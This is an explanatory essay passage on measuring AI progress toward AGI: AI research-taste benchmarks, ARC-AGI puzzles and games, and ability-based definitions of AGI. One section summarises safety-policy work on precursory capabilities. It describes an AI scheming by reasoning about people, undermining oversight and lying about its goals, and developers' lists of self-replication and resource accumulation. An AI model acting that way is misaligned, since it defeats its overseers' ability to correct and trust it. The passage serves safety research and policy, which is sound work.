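On a map like this one, the ability to do AI research would have an arrow to every other milestone, because researchers work on all of them. It would also have an arrow back to itself, since AI systems that are better at research could build still better ones. Cremer and Whittlestone mentioned automated science only as an event that might have canaries of its own.

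The AI evaluation organisation METR (2025) reports that developers have identified automated AI research as a key capability to monitor, but that there is significant disagreement about what the measurements imply. Much of the dispute is about how AI's ability to do AI research feeds back into itself. Better AI speeds up research, but the remaining improvements may be harder to find, and progress keeps accelerating only if the first effect outweighs the second. Limited computing power could also slow research, because even a brilliant researcher has to wait for experiments to finish.

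Grace and colleagues also asked respondents about an argument that, once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. Of four occupations in the survey, AI researcher was the only one for which respondents in 2023 predicted earlier automation than respondents in 2016 had. They predicted later dates for truck driver, surgeon and retail salesperson.

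### TasteVal

Many tests of AI research mix the skill of carrying out an experiment, which is mostly programming, with the skill of deciding which experiment is worth running. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to isolate the second skill, which they call experimental taste. The model under test describes an experiment in words, and a separate model, the same one in every run, programs it, runs it and reports the results. The tested model then decides what to try next.

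TasteVal has eight unpublished tasks, which include choosing training data and making a model resist malicious prompts. Each run gets 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, with the same programming model, and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline. They score taste by how much computing it saves:

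compute multiplier = hours the expert needs to reach a score / hours the model needs to reach it

The score used is the final score of whichever run did worse. If the expert's run ended after 40 hours and the model reached the same score after 20, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. OpenAI's o1 had a multiplier of 0.07, so the expert matched o1's final results with about 7% of the computing o1 used. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, at 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because results varied greatly between tasks.

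The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months before December 2025 and has doubled every three months since. But the quality of the final results has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. The two trends can differ because experiments usually bring quick gains at first and slower ones later. Suppose scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of one plus the hours spent. A model that always scores 30% higher than the expert after the same number of hours would match the expert's 40-hour result in about 16 hours, giving a multiplier of 2.4. A moderate improvement in quality can save a great deal of time, so someone who saw only the three-month doubling would probably overestimate how much better the research had become.

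Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas by having a model classify 540 of the models' final submissions. None contained a component that was new to the literature, and the better runs mostly combined published methods. The human experts' submissions contained no inventions either, so forty hours on one chip may not be enough for invention, or the tasks may not reward it.

The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real. In the strongest human runs, the experts first measured how much scores varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

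Frontier research is also messier than TasteVal, in which a fast and reliable score shows whether an idea has worked. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts had worked with the score available, so the lower figure understates how the model would compare with experts who also lacked it. But an Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average and an expert's run $9,123, so a laboratory could buy about thirty model runs for the price of one expert run.

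TasteVal leaves out choosing the problem, which may be the harder part of taste. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) came closer to testing that choice by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers agree with one another 77% of the time. Agreement is a weaker standard than results, because the researchers could be wrong about which proposal would succeed. Still, the contrast with TasteVal suggests that models are much better at working on a given problem than at choosing one.

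Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI progress. The probability that improving taste alone could sustain an acceleration rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that taste grows as quickly in frontier laboratories as in their small tasks, and that a trend less than a year old will continue.

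### Targets and thresholds

In October 2025 Sam Altman said that OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. "Intern" is vague. If it means someone who takes a problem from a supervisor and runs sensible experiments on it, TasteVal suggests that AI had reached that level by the autumn of 2026, though the best-scoring model was Anthropic's. The 2028 target presumably includes choosing problems and working without a clear score, and there is much weaker evidence that AI can do those things.

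OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 set thresholds for the same ability. A model reaches the "High" level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. One way to reach the "Critical" level is to produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. A multiplier of 2.3 does not show that AI has crossed the "Critical" threshold, because it applies only to computing for experiments, and research also depends on ideas, data and large training runs. The "High" threshold is hard for outsiders to judge because it depends on how much work OpenAI's staff get done.

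Sarma and colleagues suggest a simpler trigger. They say people who expect AGI to be far off should revise their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. The laboratories are best placed to measure how much of the research is automated, but they have reasons not to publish it, such as competition and fear of regulation. Sarma and colleagues therefore suggest that the industry or governments agree on standard ways to measure and share this information.

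### Precursory capabilities in safety policy

Safety researchers have used similar maps to look for early signs of danger. In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) define precursory capabilities as the simpler skills that a more advanced skill requires. They borrow the idea from nuclear safety, where engineers trace the chain of events that could lead to an accident. In their example, a thief who wants to rob a vault needs to be a locksmith, a locksmith needs to be good with tools, and using tools requires being able to hold them.

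Pistillo and Stix arrange these skills in zones that lead up to a red line, a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. Their main example is scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A system must be able to reason that people can affect it before it can reason that it needs to undermine human oversight. In later zones, the system can lie about its goals, and then do so under strong oversight.

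Cremer and Whittlestone looked for canaries, abilities with many arrows going out, whereas Pistillo and Stix trace the arrows leading into one danger to find precursory capabilities. Pistillo and Stix also make the stronger claim that the later skill is impossible without the earlier one. A single counterexample would refute that claim, and the vault example suggests one. A thief with explosives, or with a friend among the guards, doesn't need to pick locks, so a developer who watched only for locksmithing would get no warning.

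A warning can also come too early to be useful. Almost everyone can hold a screwdriver, so that skill barely helps predict who will rob a bank. Lock-picking is much more suspicious, but someone who has learned it is already close to being able to rob one. Many of the early skills for scheming are like holding a screwdriver, because any useful assistant has to be able to achieve goals and reason about other people.

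In 2024, developers already had their own partial lists of precursory capabilities. Anthropic named simpler precursors to dangerous autonomy, such as exploiting software vulnerabilities and accumulating resources, and OpenAI's list included self-replication and self-improvement. But Pistillo and Stix found that no company had a clear system for telling outsiders about these capabilities before release. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-4o in May 2024 but didn't publish its safety report until August. Pistillo and Stix recommend that developers inform government AI safety institutes as soon as they find a precursory capability in internal tests.

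### Whether naming an ability hastens it

Cremer and Whittlestone warned that a map of key abilities could also serve as a research plan. Cremer separately proposed such a use for the same interviews, to guide research on overcoming deep learning's limitations. The map itself probably had little effect, because the experts were describing problems that many researchers already knew about, and companies had plenty of commercial reasons to want AI with a better memory.

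A benchmark is riskier than a map because it gives developers a score to improve. Jaffe and Sherburn suspect that laboratories may not yet be training models directly for experimental taste, so a good measure of it could encourage them to start. Keeping the eight tasks private stops anyone from training on them, but a laboratory could follow the published method to write its own.

Pistillo and Stix would limit the risk by sending the information only to government institutes and tightening security as a capability approaches a red line. But this would make the warnings harder for outside researchers to check. Cremer and Whittlestone wanted canaries partly so that ordinary citizens could debate a technology before it arrived, and citizens can't debate warnings that are kept secret from them.

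## ARC-AGI: puzzles built to expose what AI still lacks

Cremer and Whittlestone asked experts what AI could not do. A year earlier, François Chollet, then at Google, had written 1,000 puzzles that most people could solve and AI could not. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) presented them, along with a theory of why games like chess and Go are poor tests of intelligence. The puzzles became the first version of ARC-AGI, a series of tests that ARC Prize now runs.

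### Two ways to buy a skill

ARC Prize's definition of AGI goes back to Chollet's argument that developers can make a system skilled at a task by building in knowledge, as IBM did for Deep Blue, or by supplying data. Using data alone, a program could store millions of situations from a video game, each with a good move, and handle a new situation by copying the move from the most similar stored one. With enough data it would play very well, but it would have learned nothing it could use in another game.

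OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players at the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play. It could play only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, while a strong human player can often do well with a new character on the first try. Within days of the program's public release, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

Chollet therefore defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. If two systems have similar knowledge and get equal practice at unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

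### Priors, experience and generalisation difficulty

Chollet made the definition exact by measuring knowledge relative to the length of the shortest computer program that solves a task. A system's *priors* are the fraction of that program it already has, in effect, before it starts learning the task. Its *experience* is the relevant new information it receives during practice, divided by the program's length. Information that the system fails to absorb and has to receive again counts twice, so slow learners accumulate more experience.

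*Generalisation difficulty* is the fraction of the solution still missing given both the initial system and the simplest program that gets all the practice examples right. Chollet illustrated it with points on a line. The practice examples label −0.75 false and 0.15 true, and the simplest rule that fits them is that positive numbers are true. That rule fails on the test point, −0.1, which is labelled true. A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right.

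For each task, the formula is roughly

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and a system's intelligence is the average over many tasks, weighted by how much we value each one. Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long. Two systems each start with 200 of those bits, so their priors are 0.2, and the generalisation difficulty is 0.4 for both. One system absorbs 400 relevant bits the first time it meets them, which gives an experience of 0.4. The other has to meet them two and a half times, which gives 1.0. If both end up with a skill of 1, the fast learner scores 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, and the slow one 0.4/1.2, or 0.33.

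Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real system, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a given task. Chollet offered the formula as a guide to designing tests and recommended comparing only systems with similar priors. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. Chollet had not claimed that it did, and presented his definition of intelligence as one useful choice among many.

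### A puzzle in four grids

Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids that demonstrate a rule, and a final grid to which the solver has to apply it. To try to give everyone the same prior knowledge, the puzzles require only what some developmental psychologists call core knowledge, which people seem to have from birth or soon after. It covers how small numbers and simple shapes work, that objects hold together and persist, and that some things pursue goals. The puzzles contain no words, arrows or pictures of familiar things.

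ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* includes a small example in which numbers stand for colours and 0 is the background. A slash separates the top row from the bottom row.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | 1 0 / 0 0 | 1 1 / 1 1 |
| Demonstration 2 | 0 0 / 4 0 | 4 4 / 4 4 |
| Demonstration 3 | 0 0 / 6 0 | 6 6 / 6 6 |
| Test | 0 0 / 0 8 | ? |

The answer is a grid full of 8s, because the rule is to fill the grid with the one colour that stands out. A program that had memorised what to do with colours 1, 4 and 6 would fail, because 8 appears in none of the demonstrations. A program that had learned to look in the left-hand column would also fail, because the coloured cell was there in every demonstration but is somewhere else in the test. Real puzzles use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and much less obvious rules, such as extending a diagonal line until it bounces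 off an obstacle. The solver gets no credit unless the grid's size and every cell are correct.

Chollet listed several weaknesses of the test in 2019. Nobody had measured how difficult it was to generalise to each puzzle, or shown that doing well on the puzzles predicted doing well at anything else. With only a thousand puzzles, someone might also find a shortcut.

### ARC-AGI-1 and o3

The puzzles remained difficult for AI for about five years. The first public competition, in 2020, drew 913 teams, and the winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written grid operations. Language models did much worse, with GPT-3 scoring 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scoring 5% in 2024. An entry in the 2024 competition scored 53.5% with the help of test-time training, in which a model adjusts its weights on each puzzle's demonstrations before answering.

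On December 20, 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) announced that a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, had scored 75.7%. It made six attempts per puzzle, which ARC Prize later estimated cost $26 per puzzle. With 1,024 attempts, it scored 87.5% and cost $4,560 per puzzle. Gaining those 12 points therefore multiplied the cost by about 175. A person would solve a puzzle for about $5.

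ARC Prize called this a genuine breakthrough, and it is the best evidence that an ARC-AGI score can signal wider progress. The score had barely risen during four years of larger language models, then jumped when a new way of using them was introduced. The same kind of reasoning soon made AI agents much more useful for programming. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on three quarters of the public training puzzles, so familiarity with the format may explain some of the rise, but it is unlikely to explain all 70 points.

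In 2019, Chollet speculated that a human-level ARC solver could learn about the same range of tasks as people can from a handful of demonstrations, but he warned that this might prove as wrong as earlier hopes for chess. The o3 preview's result counted against the idea, because the model approached human level on the puzzles without having anything like that range. It even failed some puzzles that people found very easy, and ARC Prize concluded that it was not AGI.

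### ARC-AGI-2 and the return of training data

ARC Prize (2025) introduced ARC-AGI-2 on March 24, 2025. The new puzzles kept the same format but had harder rules. Several rules might interact, or a rule might apply differently depending on, say, the colour of a shape's border. People took about five minutes to solve an average puzzle, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that the best entry in that year's competition, which limited teams to modest hardware, scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle.

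By March 2026, The Decoder was describing both versions as effectively saturated. ARC Prize suspected that part of this progress came from training on ARC-AGI data. Its technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test in which Google's Gemini 3 referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC-AGI uses those colours, but the prompt had mentioned neither the colours nor ARC-AGI. The model had evidently been trained on a lot of ARC-AGI data.

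Keeping the test puzzles secret doesn't solve this problem if they closely resemble the public ones. A developer can repeatedly have a model invent new puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of puzzles, little in the secret set will be unfamiliar to the model. Chollet had wanted to avoid tasks for which developers could generate data at will. ARC reasonably met that condition in 2019, but it no longer did once models became good enough to write the puzzles.

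*PotARCin* (2026) tested whether models that produce the right grid also understand the rule. GPT-5.4, at a low reasoning setting, solved 84.2% of a set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in the usual way. It passed all five of the study's other tests, which included defining the rule, generating examples of it and inverting it, on only 46.6%. This combined score is low partly because it requires passing every test. The model passed each one between 74% and 85% of the time, and if its errors had been independent, it would have passed all five on just 34% of the puzzles. It did worst at defining the rule, but many people also struggle to put into words a pattern they can follow.

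Small teams also beat ARC-AGI-2. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% in the competition that ended in December 2026, and that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%. A network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, well above the previous year's winning score. A network that small is presumably useless for most other purposes, so a moderate score on ARC-AGI-2 no longer requires anything close to general ability.

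### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to find out by experiment. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) describes a game called FT09, in which small patterned tiles show which of their neighbours must match a reference colour and which must differ from it.

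Chollet had suggested something similar in 2019, when he proposed letting test-takers interact with a puzzle and measuring how much feedback they needed. ARC Prize wanted the games to test exploring, modelling how a game works, choosing a goal, and planning how to reach it. It hired developers to build the games and set a rule for novelty that echoes Chollet's formula. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. Only 25 games are public, and ARC Prize made the private ones harder and different from them, so that practising on the public games would help less.

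The games had to be easy for people, but a game could meet this standard even if most people failed it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes sessions in San Francisco with 458 members of the public, who each had one attempt at a game. ARC Prize calls the games "100% solvable by humans" because at least two people finished every one. All ten people who tried a game called R11L finished it, but only two of fourteen finished BP35. Across the public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) were successful.

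### Counting actions

A player's score depends on how many actions it takes to finish each level. For a level that the AI completes,

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

If the human baseline is ten actions and the AI takes twenty, it scores (10/20)², or 25%. Without the square, it would score 50%, which ARC Prize considered too generous. An AI that took a hundred actions would score 1%, but in official runs ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human median, so any level it completes earns at least 4%.

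Later levels count for more, since they combine what the player should have learned earlier. Suppose an AI plays a game with five levels. It matches the human baseline on the first three, takes twice as many actions on the fourth, and never finishes the fifth. Weighting each level by its number gives

(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) / 15 = 7/15, or 47%

Thinking is free. The score counts only moves in the game, however long the model reasons between them.

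At first, the baseline for each level was the second-best human result. ARC Prize changed it to the median result among players who completed the level, after nearly a million recorded plays of the public games exposed two problems. One problem was that the second-best result often involved luck, which would affect a typical result less. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice without enough information, and a wrong guess could put the lowest number of actions out of reach even for someone who reasoned well.

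Suppose five people finish a level in 8, 10, 14, 16 and 30 actions, and an AI takes 20. The AI scores (10/20)², or 25%, when measured against the second-best player, and (14/20)², or 49%, when measured against the median player.

The other problem was that each level's score was capped at 100%, so a player who did badly on one level would finish below 100% even after easily beating the baseline on all the others. ARC Prize raised the cap to 115%. (The equation in its technical report applies the cap before squaring, which would allow about 132%.) A game's total still can't exceed the weighted share of levels the player completed. Together, the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point at the time.

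### From 0.5% to 99.9%

The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and ARC Prize still described the games as hard for AI. GPT-6 Astra came out in September.

| Model | Reported | ARC Prize's standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
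| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

The December figures come from Faisal. Competition entries have to run offline on limited hardware, and the team Tufa Labs won with a score of 72.56%. A $700,000 prize for the first eligible entry to score 100% remains unclaimed.

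With the provider's harness, Astra used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the median person, and it used fewer than the median on 96% of levels. Each level's median excludes people who gave up on it, so Astra was being compared with successful players, who are better than typical players. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize had paid its human testers about $13 per game.

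ARC Prize had expected machines to need more actions than people even after machines could finish the games. It found that a frontier model that understood how a game worked usually played it about as efficiently as a person, so the score, which ARC Prize had designed to measure degrees of efficiency, mostly showed whether a model had worked out the rules. In its notes, Astra described the games in its own shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a planned series of changes to coloured mechanisms.

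Counting actions measures the experience in Chollet's formula but not the priors, which for Astra include any useful knowledge it gained from its training text. The formula hardly penalises knowledge that is irrelevant to the task, so a large amount of text is not a problem in itself, but nobody knows how much of it is relevant. OpenAI was studying the public games closely by July, and ARC Prize can't inspect a commercial model's training data. Astra may have practised on similar games, though there is no direct evidence that it did.

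### The model or the harness

The 37-point gap between Astra's two scores came from using different harnesses. The standard harness keeps only the model's notes between moves, while the provider's also keeps the model's private reasoning and condenses the conversation when it gets too long.

OpenAI had made the case for this two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It wrote that its researchers were puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8%, because the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics. They found that ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest moves too. When OpenAI kept the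 reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

OpenAI argued that it trains its models with these settings and that people use them that way in ChatGPT, so a test without the settings measures a product that nobody uses. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but the argument is a good one.

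ARC Prize's policy at launch was to give every model the same short prompt and no tools, because a clever harness can contain much of the intelligence the test is meant to measure. Researchers at Duke University had built a harness while looking at three of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The harness contained human insight that helped only on the games it suited. ARC Prize also released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying a person's moves.

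Results on the public games therefore need particular caution. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% on these games using a harness from the chip maker Nvidia, in which the model writes and runs code to simulate each game. That is more than six times the score ARC Prize measured without the harness, though the two tests had different budgets.

These objections don't apply in the same way to the provider's harness, which contains no advice about the games and only lets a model retain its own reasoning between moves. The human testers could remember their reasoning without needing notes. Under the standard harness's limits, a person would forget everything between moves except what was on a notepad, and might play badly without being a slow learner.

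Depending on the level of reasoning effort, Astra scored from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard harness. In the provider's harness, it scored at least 96.7% at every level, even with extended reasoning switched off. Remembering its reasoning would not have helped this much if Astra had lacked the ability to work out the games. The scores from the provider's harness are therefore the better measure of whether Astra can learn games like these, and those from the standard harness show how well it manages with notes alone.

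ARC Prize now reports scores from both the standard harness and providers' own harnesses. It keeps the standard harness to test every company's models under the same conditions, and because it believes a future AGI should be able to succeed under them. It reports scores from providers' harnesses because people also want to know what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. The choice of harness can change the ranking. GPT-6.2 Astra has a perfect score in its provider's harness, but Claude Fable 5.2 beats it by 11 points in the standard one.

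The boundary between model and harness also moves. Outsiders first got language models to reason step by step through prompting, and developers later trained the technique into the models. ARC Prize expected the best ideas from ARC-AGI-3 harnesses to be absorbed into models in the same way. For now, a good harness can greatly improve a weaker model's results. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a competition entry that scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 public leaderboard with an open model running on a single graphics card. The entry keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. Frieder credits the result to many complementary design and training choices rather than to any single component. Such an entry is good engineering, but because people built it for these games, its score is weaker evidence of general intelligence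 than a lower score from an unprepared model would be.

### Building the next test

ARC Prize looks for something that people do easily and AI does badly, builds a test of it, and starts again when AI catches up. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years, ARC-AGI-2 about one, and ARC-AGI-3 less than six months. This trend is weak evidence that the gaps are running out, because there have been only three tests, and their lifetimes also depend on how hard ARC Prize made them and how much attention companies gave them. Almost nobody was working on ARC in 2019, whereas 8,466 teams entered the two competitions in 2026.

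The scores don't measure distance to AGI either. ARC Prize chooses tasks because current AI fails at them, so scores on a new version start near zero however capable AI already is. Claude Opus 4.6's score of 0.5% in March 2026 didn't mean it was 0.5% of the way to AGI, and AI hadn't covered the remaining 99.5% by September. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% even though it could solve a famous problem in mathematics. Its score did reveal a real weakness, at least in how the model coped without its own past reasoning, but showed very little about what else the model could do.

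In its report on o3, ARC Prize proposed that AGI will have arrived, and the series should end, when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This is a sensible criterion, but failing to find such a task doesn't prove that none can be created. Designers might run out of ideas while AI still has weaknesses, especially if they look only at small coloured grids, which could never reveal that a robot can't make coffee or that an agent forgets what it learned last month. The amount of work needed to find the next gap might be more informative. If designers had to discard a hundred promising ideas for every one that AI still failed, and other groups working on different kinds of tasks had the same experience, we would have some reason to think that few gaps were left.

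When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same moves always produce the same response, whereas much of the real world is open-ended. ARC Prize is now considering how to test whether AI can improve itself and come up with original ideas. According to Faisal, ARC-AGI-4 is due in early 2027 and will require systems to invent something new.

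This may be hard to reconcile with the idea behind the series. The earlier tests were persuasive because ordinary people could pass them without training, so a machine's failure showed that it lacked something basic. Most people rarely have an idea that is new to the world, and in TasteVal even the experts' submissions contained no inventions. ARC-AGI-4 can still compare machines with ordinary people if it requires only small inventions, such as finding an unusual use for a familiar object. But if it requires original science, a model could fail and still match nearly all people.

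## Scoring AI against a list of human mental abilities

ARC Prize looks for one weakness at a time, so a perfect score on its games doesn't show how many others remain. Other researchers list what a human mind can do and check AI against each item. Nobody knows what AGI will look like, so they use the human mind as a stand-in, because people are a working example of general intelligence and psychologists have been testing them for more than a century. Researchers can then calculate how far AI is from AGI, provided they agree on which abilities to list, whose performance counts as human level and how to combine the results.

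### Levels of AGI

Google DeepMind's *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sorts AI systems by performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so a tester would compare its English writing only with that of people who are fluent and literate in English. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches that standard, and is rated either narrow or general.

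| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
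| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaZero; AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

A general system is rated at the highest level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the leading language models were Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, which made them Emerging AGI overall. They thought Competent AGI came closest to what most people mean by AGI. *From AGI to ASI* (June 2026) adopts that meaning and describes the models of the time as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. If so, the first AGI will already be superhuman at many tasks when it becomes competent at the rest.

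The scheme provides a vocabulary but no test. Morris and colleagues did not specify which tasks belong on the list or what proportion of them a system must pass, though they expected the proportion to be very high but probably below 100%. They insisted on including *metacognitive* tasks, which involve managing one's own thinking, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.

Having only two values for generality also hides a lot of progress, because a system competent at a third of all cognitive tasks gets the same label, "narrow", as a chess program. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports this criticism by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who proposed five levels of generality instead. One of their levels, described in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), requires an agent to operate successfully across most human cognitive domains, so anyone applying it has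 to decide what those domains are.

### Ten domains from the study of human intelligence

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into domains taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a psychological theory that it calls the most empirically validated model of human intelligence. The paper's 33 authors include Gary Marcus and the psychologist Kevin McGrew, who helped combine the older theories that make up CHC.

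CHC theory comes from *factor analysis*, in which psychologists give many people many different tests and see which scores rise and fall together. For instance, if people with large vocabularies tend to know more history, while people who are good at rotating shapes in their heads tend to be good at mazes, the four tests probably reflect two underlying abilities, or factors. The theory arranges the factors in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests now follow CHC theory.

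McGrew's version has 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and built ten domains from the rest, with some changes. For example, McGrew lists long-term storage and retrieval as one ability, but they score it as two. Each domain is worth 10% of the total score.

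| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Spelling through to composition | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic through to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Unfamiliar problems, planning, other people's beliefs | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing words, sounds and images in mind | 2% | 4% |
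| Long-term memory storage | Learning from recent experience | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently without inventing it | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

A draft put GPT-5 at 58%, and some later work uses that figure. GPT-5 has what researchers call a *jagged profile*, with abilities far above human level in some areas and below it in others. It has more factual knowledge than any person and gets full marks for mathematics, but it scores zero for retaining what someone told it the day before.

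Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks and give examples rather than releasing a fixed set of questions, and they let testers use the best available data for each task. In one working-memory item, the system has to put a list of made-up words in alphabetical order. In a reasoning item, it has to say whether a shopper is likely to know that the crisps in a can are mouldy. Another reasoning item is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the system has to work out a hidden sorting rule after being told only whether each choice was right or wrong. The long-term storage items require a delay, and include recalling a grocery list, summarising the end of yesterday's draft, and formatting a balance sheet to a standard mentioned earlier in the week.

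People grade the answers, so two graders could arrive at different totals, but developers can't reach 100% by training on one published data set. Hendrycks and colleagues treat a good score on any existing data set as necessary but usually not sufficient. They advise testers to rephrase questions in case a model has already seen them.

On their project website, Hendrycks and colleagues list scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so its 57% score is a poor guide to the models of late 2026. Results on other tests can't fill the gap completely. When AGI Society compared GPT-6 Astra with proposed tests of general intelligence in September 2026, it found that nobody had directly evaluated the model on some of the proposed dimensions.

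### Whether notes count as memory

GPT-5 scores zero for storage partly because the scoring doesn't count workarounds for missing memory. A model can use a long context window to keep a conversation or a whole codebase in view, and it can look up facts it fails to recall. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that long contexts take a lot of computation and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience, and that searching a database can't replace a memory that changes as the system learns.

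Burnell and colleagues take the opposite approach. They favour testing a whole system with its tools, and they stay neutral about how its memory works. Under their rule, an assistant that saves a grocery list to a file and reads the file the next day has remembered the list. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds a related gap in the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which does not state whether performing well when prompted is enough to meet it.

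A longer test would settle more than a rule about tools would. If notes fail over several weeks, a test of that length will show it, and if they don't, it is hard to see why the mechanism should matter to a definition based on what a system can do. The storage tasks would need to include skills as well as facts, because what a carpenter learns from a year of practice is much harder to write down than a grocery list. By this standard, the models that improved over ten playthroughs of Epoch AI's board game might now deserve a few points for storage.

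However, the tools have to exist. The writer Benjamin Todd argues in *Do we already have AGI?* that if the missing part is a harness nobody has built, we don't yet have AGI. He also rejects the claim that today's models have all the raw intelligence they need and lack only the right harness, because he thinks some of the gaps are in the models' own skills.

### Ninety per cent with amnesia

Suppose one system scores 90 out of 100 in nine domains and zero in the tenth, while another scores 81 in all ten. Both have an arithmetic mean of 81, since (9 × 90 + 0)/10 = 81. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, is zero for the first system and 81 for the second.

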